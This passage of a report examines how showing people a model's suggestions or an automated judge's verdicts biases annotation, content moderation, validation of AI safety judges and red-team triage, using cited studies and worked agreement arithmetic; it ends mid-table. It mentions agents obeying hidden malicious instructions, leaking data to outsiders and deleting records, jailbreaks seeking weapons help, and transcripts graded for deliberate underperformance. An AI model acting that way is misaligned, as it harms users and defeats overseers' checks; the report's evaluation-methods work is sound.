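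Blind labels weaken the loop. If half of the annotators in this example never see the model's suggestion, a copying rate of 0.5 among the other half has the same effect as a rate of 0.25 among everyone, which is below 0.29, so the error would disappear in the next model.

Blind labels also help show whether a model needs correcting. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, compared GPT-4's annotations with human labels and found that the quality of GPT-4's annotations was generally high but varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset. They conclude that developers need human labels to check automated ones. If annotators have already seen the model's answers, the tasks where it does badly will be harder to find.

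## Flags and hints in content moderation

Unlike an annotator's label, which goes into a dataset, a moderator's decision immediately determines whether a post stays up. Moderation tools use a model's output to choose which posts people review, point to the suspect part of a post, and suggest which rule it breaks. Each of these uses can cause errors of both commission and omission.

### Choosing which posts people review

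Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a language model on a live review queue at Google. Users had reported every item in the queue, but about 90% of the reports were wrong. For 30 days, the model rated a sample of 2,700 items while moderators handled them as usual, and nobody acted on its ratings. The researchers estimated that filtering with the model would have cut the number of items sent to human review by 41.5% while still passing on 95.1% of the violations.

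On these figures, about 270 of the 2,700 items broke a rule. The filter would have cleared about 1,120 items, including about 13 violations. The error rate is low, but moderators would never see those 13 items. The model was PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably miss fewer violations.

Thomas and colleagues also simulated a filter that acts on clear violations without human review. At a threshold where 95% of its flags were correct, it caught 61% of hate speech and 49% of harassment. The other 5% of its flags were commission errors, which in practice might be discovered only if users appealed.

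A model can also flag human decisions for a second look. When Thomas and colleagues compared PaLM 2's verdicts with decisions that Google's raters had made earlier, the two differed on 7.4% of comments. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements about hate speech and agreed with the model in 49 cases and with the raters in 43. In one case, the rater may have missed that "88" is a Nazi code. The researchers were not trained policy experts, so their verdicts are uncertain. Still, the model could flag possible mistakes without influencing the original decisions, because it gave its verdicts afterwards.

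Using a model's confidence to choose which posts moderators review can keep disputed posts from reaching them. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* tested one commercial model on 142,658 comments. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided human raters most. On average, only about half of the raters had called a comment toxic when the model gave it a 97% probability of being toxic.

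Disputed comments would be rarer in ordinary traffic than in the study, because the researcher deliberately included extra ones. The problem also depends on the model, since the confidence of classifiers built to detect toxicity did reflect human disagreement.

One remedy was to ask the cheap model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and look for comments where several answers were uncertain. This found disputed comments much better than the model's ordinary confidence did, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But ordinary confidence was better at choosing the comments where a human decision would save the platform the most.

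The posts that raters disagree about most aren't always the ones where a decision risks the most harm, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that leaving a toxic post up does 4 units of harm and removing a harmless one does 1, and that we treat the share of raters who call a post toxic as the probability that it is. If half of them do, the expected harm is 2 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it, so a platform trying to minimize harm may remove it without asking a moderator. If only 20% do, the expected harm is 0.8 either way, so the platform would send the post to moderators even though most raters consider it harmless.

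People can also specify in advance where a model may act. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues had 240 crowd workers write keyword rules that limited a toxicity classifier to comments on which it seemed reliable. The combination outperformed both the classifier alone and keyword rules alone on comments like those in the classifier's training data. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, it outperformed only the classifier.

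Lai and colleagues had also run a version of the classifier that reported comments to the moderators of one Reddit community. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Employed moderators usually can't switch a tool off. They might learn to dismiss its flags, including the correct ones, although this is an inference.

### Pointing to the suspect part

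*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma et al., 2022) describes a tool for Google raters who check videos against hundreds of detailed rules and have too little time to watch everything. The tool gives them "hints" about where violations may be. The first version graphed the model's scores along the video's timeline. A later version also marked segments, named the rule that each seemed to break, and let raters accept or reject each hint.

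One expert and two ordinary raters reviewed each video, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct. In the table, precision is the share of raters' violation judgments that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that raters caught.

| Videos | Comparison | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Graph, compared with no hints | +9.8% | +1.4% |
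| Ordinary traffic | Graph and segments, compared with graph alone | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Only videos with hints | Graph, compared with no hints | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Only videos with hints | Graph and segments, compared with graph alone | +7.0% | +14.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 14.3% gain would raise recall from, say, 60% to about 69%. The graph also shortened reviews of violating videos, by 14% for videos over 10 minutes long and 20% for videos over 30 minutes. Adding marked segments lengthened reviews by 3%, but raters recorded 24% more violating segments per video.

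Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of automation bias. Raters accepted 35% of the marked segments, which is close to the 40% minimum precision the researchers had set for the model. But similar percentages don't show that raters accepted the right segments. If 40 of 100 marked segments were correct, raters who accepted 35 at random would accept about 14 correct segments and 21 wrong ones.

There is better evidence that raters kept searching for themselves, because 56% of the violating segments they recorded did not overlap with any hint. They might still have found more without the hints.

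The accuracy gains also depend on whether the experts saw the hints. Deodhar and colleagues argue that their measure is safe from automation bias because the experts looked "beyond" the hints, which suggests that the experts could see the hints too. If so, a misleading hint could sway both an expert and an ordinary rater, and their shared mistake would count as a correct decision.

Thomas and colleagues tested a simpler aid, which highlighted keywords that a language model had given as reasons for its verdict. Over two weeks, raters' recall was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the previous two weeks, when the same raters had reviewed different items. Their speed did not change significantly. These gains are large, but the raters had all volunteered for the feature, and their enthusiasm, the different posts or a change in the queue could account for part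 of the improvement.

### Suggesting which rule a post breaks

A suggested rule can lead to a commission error even when the post breaks a rule, because the moderator may remove the post for the wrong reason. That could bring the wrong penalty or send the case to the wrong team. The suggestion can also cause an omission error if the post breaks two rules and the moderator stops after confirming the suggested one.

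The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested a reporting form modelled on Facebook's with 450 people in Germany, who were ordinary users rather than moderators. Each participant saw a feed with two illegal posts and had to choose the German legal provision that each post broke.

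One group worked without AI. Another saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the third group saw the strongest supporting arguments for the wrong provision.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
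|---|---|---|
| One highlighted provision | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The table has no score for people working without help, but the method used earlier for the mammography experiment gives a copying rate of about 0.41 for the highlighted provision and 0.08 for the arguments. It also implies that people working alone would have been right about 78% of the time based on one group's results and about 80% based on the other's. Sekwenz and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the two estimates should be similar, and their agreement makes the method more credible here.

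The arguments took longer to use, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the AI was right. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that wrong help did the most damage when the suggested provision was close to the right one, and the least when it was irrelevant. Moderators who can reject irrelevant suggestions may therefore still accept wrong ones that seem plausible.

Explanations of a post's hidden meaning have a similar weakness. In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowd workers acted as moderators and chose one of four actions for each of 30 posts. Some saw an explanation of which group the post targeted and what stereotype it implied, or of why the post was harmless. Experts wrote the explanations for one group of participants, and GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, wrote them for another.

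Expert explanations raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.5%, but GPT-3.5's explanations left it unchanged. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts from 44.1% to 46.5%, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.9% on harmless posts that looked toxic. Both kinds of explanation added four to five seconds to a typical decision, which took about 11 seconds without them.

A single explanation can influence people more strongly than the averages show. When GPT-3.5 correctly explained the prejudice in a post about a transgender woman, the share of participants who flagged it rose from about 40% to 60%. When it described a joke about incest in Alabama as a harmless joke about two websites, the share who flagged that post fell from 55% to 40%. GPT-3.5 explained 60% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, and the later GPT-4 explained 80%. Better models mislead people less often, but Zhang and colleagues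 give no reason to think each wrong explanation does less harm.

Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) noted in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that researchers had seldom studied professional moderators, and recruited 25 from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the post's target and abusive words highlighted and labelled. In each set, 80 posts broke no rule, but any explanation shown implied that they did.

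The highlighted words reduced moderators' time per post by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%. The displayed rule had no effect on speed, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Neither display significantly changed accuracy, even on the 80 harmless posts.

This result is encouraging, but several features of the task made it easier to resist a wrong flag. The posts were short, so moderators could check the explanation in seconds, and they already knew their platform's rules well. About 90% of the thousands of posts they judged were violations, so they may have expected violations even without a flag. Calabrese and colleagues did not test whether a missing flag causes omission errors, because no violating post appeared with a "safe" verdict.

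### The same ads with findings shown and hidden

The study by Agarwaal and colleagues described earlier is the closest test of how people judge the same items with and without an automated judge's findings. Reviewers of 60 AI-generated ads marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes with the findings shown and 26% with them hidden. One reviewer who worked under both conditions showed a similar gap.

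One such scene is enough to reject an ad, so the majority's marks would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads in the full set. But nobody had independently established which of these scenes contained a defect, so the study does not show how many of the extra marks were correct.

Reviewers may have followed the judge too readily. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product, but only 26 of its 56 flags were right (a precision of 0.46) on 120 scenes from other ads that people had labelled without seeing its output.

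The marks of the reviewer who had never seen the findings are also weak evidence that the judge is accurate. The judge had flagged 74% of the scenes this reviewer marked, but it had flagged 68% of all scenes, so the overlap could be due to chance. The judge had flagged 93% of the scenes marked by the reviewer who had seen the findings two weeks earlier, but that reviewer may have remembered some findings or marked only the most obvious defects.

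A competing explanation is that people miss defects when nobody points them out. The defects included an extra pocket on a pair of trousers and a suitcase wheel in the wrong place, which are easy to overlook in a 15-second ad. The judge caught 26 of the 29 defective scenes in the independently labelled set, so its flags carried information. When the two reviewers couldn't see the findings, they hardly agreed about the product, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so at least one of them must have made many mistakes.

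Tiredness may explain part of the gap. Without findings, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, the same reviewer marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same ads. But the gap was already 36 points in the first 20 ads. The other reviewer also sped up but marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. Even in unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, the typical time with findings, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority on the same ads.

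Reviewers accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on the product, but 61% of those about its shape, colour, logo or markings. Garbled text is easy to confirm by looking, so the difference suggests that reviewers checked at least some of the findings.

The gap between 75% acceptance and 0.46 precision does not prove over-reliance, because a judge's flags are right more often when defects are more common. In the independently labelled set, the judge flagged 90% of defective scenes and 33% of clean ones. If it flagged scenes in the 60 ads at the same rates, its overall flag rate of 68% implies that about 62% of the scenes in those ads were defective and about 81% of its flags were right. The reviewers who saw the findings would then have been close to the truth, and those who did not would have missed more than half of the defects.

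If the judge instead flagged 60% of the clean scenes in these ads, perhaps because the products were unfamiliar, the same overall flag rate would imply that only about 27% of scenes were defective and about 36% of the judge's flags were correct. The unaided reviewers would then have marked about the right number of scenes, and most of the extra marks would have been commission errors. The study's results are compatible with either case.

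To tell them apart, someone would have to label the same scenes without seeing the findings, and carefully enough to spot a misplaced wheel. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that the people who labelled their independent set missed subtle defects. Some of the judge's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real defects, in which case its true precision was higher than 0.46.

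## Checking an automated judge against people who have seen its verdict

Safety evaluations can produce far more material than people can read. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the files and program output they read, and collected 41,824 attack runs. An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded. Evaluators usually justify relying on a judge like this by having people label a small sample and reporting how often the judge matches their labels.

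Agreement between an automated judge and human reviewers is evidence of the judge's accuracy only if the reviewers reached their verdicts independently. If they saw the judge's verdict first, some of the agreement may come from its influence on them. GPT-4's score rose in this way in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. In the video-ad study, reviewers accepted a larger share of the judge's product findings than blind labels on other ads had confirmed.

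### How much copying inflates agreement

Let A be the share of items on which the judge agrees with blind labels, and c the copying rate. On the copied items, agreement is certain. On the rest, it stays at A:

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × A

With A = 0.80 and c = 0.40, observed agreement is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.88.

Raw agreement can also be high by luck. If 95% of outputs are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless will agree with people about 95% of the time. Evaluators therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

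kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for a judge that calls everything harmless, and 1 for perfect agreement. When both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 and 88% gives 0.76. Kappa can't remove the effect of reviewers copying the judge's verdict, because it calculates chance agreement as if the judge and the reviewer had labelled independently.

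The table uses an invented sample of 200 outputs. Blind reviewers call 100 of them harmful, and the judge misses 20 of those and wrongly flags 20 others. The judge therefore agrees with blind reviewers 80% of the time, as often as two blind reviewers agree with each other.

| Measure | Blind labels | Labels with a copying rate of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 80% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa with the judge | 0.60 | 0.76 |
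| Harmful outputs that the judge appears to miss | 20% | 12% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 80% | 83% |
| Agreement with a judge that guesses at random | 50% | 70% |

The apparent miss rate falls because reviewers accept the judge's "harmless" verdict on 8 of the 20 outputs it missed. The judge also seems to agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other (88% versus 83%), although the two rates were equal before reviewers saw its verdicts. An evaluator could easily conclude that the judge had outperformed a typical human reviewer.

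The formula assumes that reviewers copy the judge's verdict on a random set of items and decide the rest as they would have alone. Real copying is probably less even. Copying raises agreement only on items where the reviewer would otherwise have disagreed. If reviewers copied on exactly those items, agreement would reach 100% with a copying rate of just 0.20. If they copied only on items where they would have agreed anyway, it would stay at 80%. A judge's explanation can also alert reviewers to something they had overlooked. Some of the increase then reflects the judge's accuracy, but the agreement figure doesn't show how much.

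A copying rate of 0.40 is close to the earlier estimates for predictions of students' grades and for suggested legal provisions. Nobody appears to have measured this rate among people validating an automated safety judge, so the size of the inflation there is an inference.

### What reviewers saw in five validation studies

Evaluators sometimes deliberately show reviewers the automated judge's verdict. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small AI models that inspect factory products for defects. GPT-5 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance and style, and gave each answer an overall score. Five human experts then checked its evaluations of 370 answers. They saw a reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's scores and explanation, and marked whether they agreed with the evaluation. They agreed 93.8% of the time.

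Arunan and colleagues considered blind scoring and acknowledged that it would minimise anchoring. They rejected it because giving five related scores to hundreds of similar answers would exhaust the experts, while a smaller sample might be too small to be meaningful. To limit anchoring, they instead chose experts who had not helped to write or check the questions and reference answers. These experts had no earlier work of their own to defend, but the automated scores they saw could still anchor them.

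Other features of the task also favoured agreement. Experts had to give a reason only when they disagreed, and Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting one means extra work. An expert who would have scored an answer 3 might also accept a 4 as reasonable. The 93.8% is therefore the rate at which experts accepted GPT-5's scores. Blind scores would probably have matched GPT-5's less often, even if seeing its scores had not anchored the experts.

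A less tiring blind check was possible. GPT-5 also judged whether each answer was accurate, yes or no. The experts could have answered that one question for all 370 answers before seeing any of GPT-5's output. This would have taken more thought than approving a score, but only one mark per answer.

Nguyen and colleagues hid the judge's output from their three annotators, who produced 624 labels for 219 runs. At least two people labelled each run. The annotators saw the agent's task, the malicious instruction and a record of what the agent did. The researchers used software to check that this material contained no verdicts.

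GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for the main results, had a kappa of only 0.53 with the annotators' consensus and missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they decided that the agent had complied with the attack. A majority vote of three judges from different companies had a kappa of 0.92. If the annotators had seen GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and copied 40% of them, its kappa would have been about 0.7, and it would have appeared to miss about a quarter of the successful attacks instead of the actual 40%.

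GPT-4o-mini probably does better on typical runs than on these 219, because Nguyen and colleagues chose 100 of them from runs on which the three judges disagreed. Such runs made up only 9% of a larger sample. Choosing runs this way is an efficient way to find a judge's mistakes, but the results need reweighting to estimate an error rate for the whole benchmark.

The three-judge vote agreed with the annotators' consensus more closely than the annotators agreed with each other (0.92 compared with 0.85). A likely reason is that a consensus contains fewer stray mistakes than any one person's labels. Copying can produce the same pattern, as in the table, but these annotators had no verdicts to copy.

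Agreement between automated judges can't replace blind human labels. Nguyen and colleagues' three judges agreed well (kappas of 0.79 to 0.83), but the researchers point out that this would not reveal a bias all three shared. The same limit applies to Arunan and colleagues' extra check, in which Gemini 3 Flash rescored one model's answers and its overall scores agreed closely with GPT-5's (kappa of 0.88).

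That check also shows how strongly kappa depends on the mix of labels. For style, the kappa between GPT-5 and Gemini was only 0.17, even though both gave almost every answer full marks. When nearly all scores are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements greatly reduce kappa.

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* by balancing their sample. Their judge checked whether AI models had correctly turned written rules for routing customer enquiries into executable workflows. Two of the researchers labelled 100 workflows without seeing the judge's verdict or which model had produced each one. The judge had passed half of them and failed half, which fixes chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often the people choose each label. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time, so kappa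 was 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82. However, the 91% describes agreement on an evenly split sample rather than on the judge's usual mix of passes and failures.

A kappa alone doesn't show how people produced their labels. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between people and a judge that assesses AI-written tools for finding security flaws. If people labelled blind, without seeing the judge's verdicts, that figure directly measures independent agreement. But a blind kappa of 0.75 would also rise to 0.85 if reviewers saw the verdicts and copied 40% of them. Evaluators should therefore report what reviewers saw whenever they report a kappa. Even then, the kappas from these studies can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks, the samples and the questions people were asked all differ.

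Reviewers using Kaleidoscope, the evaluation tool built by Tan and colleagues, see a proposed label but must choose their own, a middle ground between approving a verdict and never seeing it. If two labels are equally common, a judge that guesses at random would have a macro F1 of about 0.5, the tool's threshold for accepting a judge. If reviewers had seen that judge's guesses and copied 40% of them, it would score about 0.7, well above the threshold.

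Copying can also make the worse judge score higher. Kaleidoscope compares several candidates, and copying raises a candidate's measured agreement if it agrees with the displayed labels more often than with blind reviewers. Suppose candidate A agrees with the displayed labels on 90% of items and with blind reviewers on 70%, while candidate B agrees with the displayed labels on 65% and with blind reviewers on 80%. B matches human judgment better, but with a copying rate of 0.40, A would agree with the recorded labels on 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78% of items and B on only 74%.

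All six pilot users who answered Tan and colleagues' questionnaire said they considered a judge's reliability score when interpreting its output. The tool could hide its suggestions on the items it uses to choose judges and still show them for most of the review.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Blind labelling can still produce a misleading figure if evaluators apply it to only some of the items. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily jailbreak prompts could get leading AI models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Its judge used GPT-5.4-mini to rate how fully each response complied, how relevant it was and how much harmful content it contained, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if all three ratings were high enough.

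To validate the judge, five members of the red team at FAR.AI, the safety organisation behind the leaderboard, labelled 600 responses. They disagreed with the judge on 84. To find out whether the judge or the label was wrong, reviewers labelled those 84 again, seeing only the request and the response. They changed 18 labels, each time to match the judge's verdict.

| Measure | Original labels | After relabelling the 84 disagreements |
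|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 516 of 600 (86.0%) | 534 of 600 (89.0%) |
| Successful jailbreaks that the judge missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Failed jailbreaks that the judge counted as successes | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement between the judge and the person but cannot lower it, even if the new labels are no better than the old ones. With two possible labels, a relabelled disagreement either stays a disagreement or becomes an agreement. Relabelling the 516 agreements could have turned some of them into disagreements, but nobody relabelled them.

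If the new labels were exactly as reliable as the originals and the team had relabelled all 600 responses, agreement should have stayed near 86%, apart from chance variation. About 18 of the 516 agreements should have become disagreements, cancelling the 18 changes in the judge's favour. If reviewers took more care the second time, some of the gain is real, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

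The judge and the original annotators probably agreed on some wrong labels. A second person independently labelled 20% of the sample and had a kappa of 0.80 with the original annotators, which means they differed on roughly one response in ten. Timm and colleagues used these extra labels only to measure consistency. If those 120 responses were typical, the judge and the original annotator had agreed on about 100 of them, so the extra labels could also have shown how many agreements were doubtful.

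Timm and colleagues describe only the relabelling as blind. If the original annotators could see the judge's verdicts, any labels they copied would be among the 516 agreements, where the recheck could not find them.

The size of the correction matters because the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" only if the judge marks it as successful on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Suppose a jailbreak works every time and the judge's misses are spread evenly. It would score 71.5% with the original miss rate, below the threshold, and 76.4% with the revised rate, above it. The misses weren't actually even across domains, but a difference of a few percentage points can still change how many universal jailbreaks a test finds. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have missed some universal jailbreaks.

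Evaluators can fix the recheck by including a random sample of agreements. The team could have mixed 100 of the 516 agreements with the 84 disagreements and had reviewers label the whole batch blind. Mixing them would also have kept reviewers from knowing that every response in front of them was in dispute. If 3 of the 100 labels had changed, we would expect about 15 changes among all 516, and the corrected agreement would be:

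(516 + 18 − 15) / 600 = 86.5%

A sample of 100 gives only a rough correction. Three changes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%, which would put agreement between roughly 82% and 88%. Relabelling more of the agreements would narrow that range.

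## Severity scores and sort order in red-team triage

*Red-team triage* means sorting and rating the findings of adversarial tests of an AI system to decide which are real and which matter most. Validation measures how often an automated judge is right across a sample, but triage relies on the judge's score for each finding. A judge that is right 93% of the time can still give a low score to the one finding that should have stopped a launch.

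No published experiment appears to compare red-team reviewers who see severity scores with those who don't. Claims about how a judge's mistakes affect these reviewers are therefore inferences.

### What a triage dashboard shows

Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* describes a commercial tool in which a judge model scores each finding from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack succeeded. The software converts this score into a severity band: Critical from 0.9, High from 0.7, Medium from 0.5, Low from 0.3 and Info below that.

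Each row of the findings table shows the band as a coloured badge and the score with a progress bar. A second badge is red for a jailbreak, yellow for a partial success and green for a refusal. Reviewers therefore see the verdict in several forms before they open the evidence. The table shows ten findings per page by default, and reviewers can filter it by severity or click the score column to put the highest scores first.

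When a reviewer expands a finding, the dashboard shows the prompt that earned the highest score and the tested model's response to it, so the judge's scores also determine which evidence the reviewer sees first. If the judge underrated a worse response from another attempt, the reviewer would have to follow a link to the full record to find it.

Dreadnode's documentation describes an Edit button that lets reviewers change a finding's type or severity and optionally explain why, but no button for agreeing with a score. Dreadnode acknowledges that its judge can overrate a response or underrate how dangerous a finding is.

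Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* describes a similar judge with four reference points: 0 for a refusal, 0.3 for partial success, 0.7 for substantial success and 1 for full compromise. By default, any score of 0.3 or more counts as a breach, a threshold chosen to include near misses.

Both scales mainly measure how far an attack got, not how much harm it could do. A chatbot that complies fully with a mildly harmful request could score 0.95, while one that reveals a crucial detail about a weapon before refusing could score 0.3. A reviewer who takes "Low" to mean "not very harmful" could misjudge the harm even if the judge applied its scale correctly.

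### How people check automated audits at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a much larger set of automated scores. The two products use the same underlying model. Other AI models probed its behaviour in about 4,100 sessions of simulated scenarios, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen dimensions. Across the wider alignment assessment, experts also read hundreds of transcripts "sampled by a variety of means". The card's overview of this work doesn't mention whether the experts could see the judge's scores.

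Anthropic considers the audit scores useful mainly for comparing models. A judge that underrates some behaviour equally in every model can still rank the models correctly, but in triage the same error could hide every finding of that behaviour.

Scores can also guide what people read. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Software built on an earlier Claude model summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts.

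*Section 4b*, a third-party summary of an alignment assessment, describes a model that graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. People reviewed 20 flagged transcripts, and one showed possible underperformance. Reviewing only flagged transcripts can't reveal problems the grader missed in the other 980.

The May card also describes a case of an earlier verdict shaping a later one. Anthropic asked an AI model to review a draft of the alignment assessment without reading or anchoring on previous reviews. When the instructions didn't include this request, the model found its review of an earlier card and produced a very similar one. Hiding a judge's score from a human reviewer serves the same purpose as the request, though this case isn't evidence about people.

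### What gets read, rated and recorded

Sort order affects which findings reviewers read. Suppose a dashboard holds 1,000 findings, 400 of which score 0.5 or more. If reviewers sort by score, highest first, a severe finding that scores 0.35 will come after at least 400 others. Reviewers who stop after 200 will never see it, however well they resist anchoring. Sorting by score still makes sense when time is limited and the judge is accurate, because it puts more of the serious findings near the top.

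The severity band gives reviewers a starting point for rating the findings they do read. A reviewer who would have rated a response High might settle on Medium after seeing Low, much as the Greek schoolteachers only partly corrected a wrong provisional mark. Bands can also exaggerate small differences, since a score of 0.69 gets a Medium badge and 0.70 gets a High one.

An edit-only workflow records a reviewer's view only when they disagree with the rating. A reviewer can accept the rating by doing nothing, but to change it they must open a form and choose a new one. This kind of extra work made participants in Beck and colleagues' study reject fewer suggestions.

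An unedited score is therefore not evidence that a reviewer agreed with it. As with a pre-filled label, the reviewer may have barely looked, or may have had doubts but left the score alone. On a dashboard, nobody may even have opened the finding, and the record looks the same in every case.

Suppose reviewers read the 200 highest-scoring findings out of 1,000 and change 20 of the scores. A manager might report that experts agreed with the judge on 98% of findings because 980 scores didn't change, but nobody read 800 of those findings. Reviewers kept 90% of the scores on the findings they did read. If their copying rate was 0.5, they would have agreed with only 80% of those scores without seeing them first, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. That 80% applies only to the judge's highest scores.

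Dreadnode recalculates its summary figures after every edit and says its dashboard "always reflects the expert-reviewed state", but this is true only of findings that experts have reviewed. The company also suggests using successful attacks and the responses to them as training data to make the tested model safer. If the judge mistakes a severe finding for a refusal and nobody corrects it, the finding will probably be missing from that data.

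### Do severe findings end up with low scores?

Sorting by score does the most harm when the automated judge tends to miss problems. Three studies compared automated judges' verdicts with human labels and found different patterns of error.

| Study | Responses the judge called safe but people called harmful | Responses the judge called harmful but people called safe |
|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) | 13% | 1% |
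| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) | about 28% | about 6% |
| *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) | about 2% | about 11% |

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, annotators labelled 200 responses without seeing any automated labels. The automated judge had labelled 100 of them safe and 100 unsafe. The annotators disagreed with the judge on 14 responses, 13 of which were harmful responses it had labelled safe.

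*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but this is the 26 harmful responses the judge missed as a share of all 270 responses. Judging from the other published figures, the judge called only about 92 responses safe, and experts rated more than a quarter of those harmful. That share would probably be lower in a set with fewer harmful responses.

A team using either of these judges would miss many harmful responses if it reviewed only the flagged ones. With the judge from *Dialectics of Alignment*, it would spend most of its time on false alarms. A team can't tell which problem it has unless it labels some of the responses the judge scored low as well as some it scored high.

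### Three judges with the same blind spot

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested whether judges could rate the harm an agent caused instead of how far an attack succeeded. The agents encountered malicious instructions while handling email, calendars and files. The study's seven-level scale distinguishes between an agent that saves an attacker's note in a private file and one that gives an outsider access to a sensitive document, which a simple success score treats as the same.

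| Level | Worst outcome | Episodes in the judged sample |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harm | 94 |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible effect on the user alone | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible effect on the user alone | 11 |
| L4 | Effect on another person or shared data | 79 |
| L5 | Someone gained new access or powers | 1 |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that escalated | 3 |

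A computer program set the reference level for each episode from the log of the agent's actions and the attacker's goal. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then rated plain-language accounts of the same 188 episodes, without seeing the program's rating or each other's. They matched the program exactly on 90%, 86% and 97% of episodes, respectively. The three models also agreed closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.91.

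Yet all three judges rated every escalating chain L4, two levels below the reference. The agreement figures barely reflect this error because there were only three chains. A judge that rated every harmless episode L0 and every harmful one L4 would have matched the program on 173 of the 188 episodes, or 92%. That is better than two of the three real judges, even though such a judge could not distinguish degrees of harm.

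The average error also hides the problem. The judges rated episodes slightly too high overall, partly because they mistook some harmless actions for attacks, so a team that knew only this average might assume its judges were erring on the side of caution.

Three chains are too few to show how often judges make this mistake, and the reference rating is debatable. In the study's example of an L6 chain, an agent sends information to an outsider and then deletes the record. But the scale puts the first action at L4 and an ordinary deletion at L3, so a judge could reasonably doubt that the second step is an escalation. Human experts, who did not rate these episodes, might also disagree about it.

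If the judges are wrong, an anchored reviewer would repeat their error. Separate mistakes produce differing scores, which give a reviewer reason to look closely, but a shared mistake produces three matching scores that are easier to trust. Sorting by score would make the error harder to catch, because the three chains would be mixed in with 79 ordinary L4 episodes. A reviewer who filtered for L5 and above would see one episode and none of the chains.

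*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's May assessment, argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. But the three judges in Owiredu-Ashley's study gave the chains the same rating even though they came from different companies.

A yes-or-no verdict can hide a finding entirely. In one episode, the benchmark's check recorded a successful defence even though the agent's action had reached an outsider, an outcome the program rated L4. A reviewer who filtered for successful attacks would not have seen it.

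### Ten severe findings in the low band

Suppose ten severe findings have scores in the Low band, and reviewers working unaided recognise 80% of severe findings. The rates in this example are illustrative.

If reviewers read all ten findings without seeing the scores, they catch 10 × 0.8 = 8 of them. If they see the low scores and copy them half the time, they judge only five findings themselves and catch 5 × 0.8 = 4. Sort order and the edit-only workflow can further reduce the number they catch.

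| What reviewers do | Severe findings corrected, on average |
|---|---|
| Read all ten blind and record every rating | 8 |
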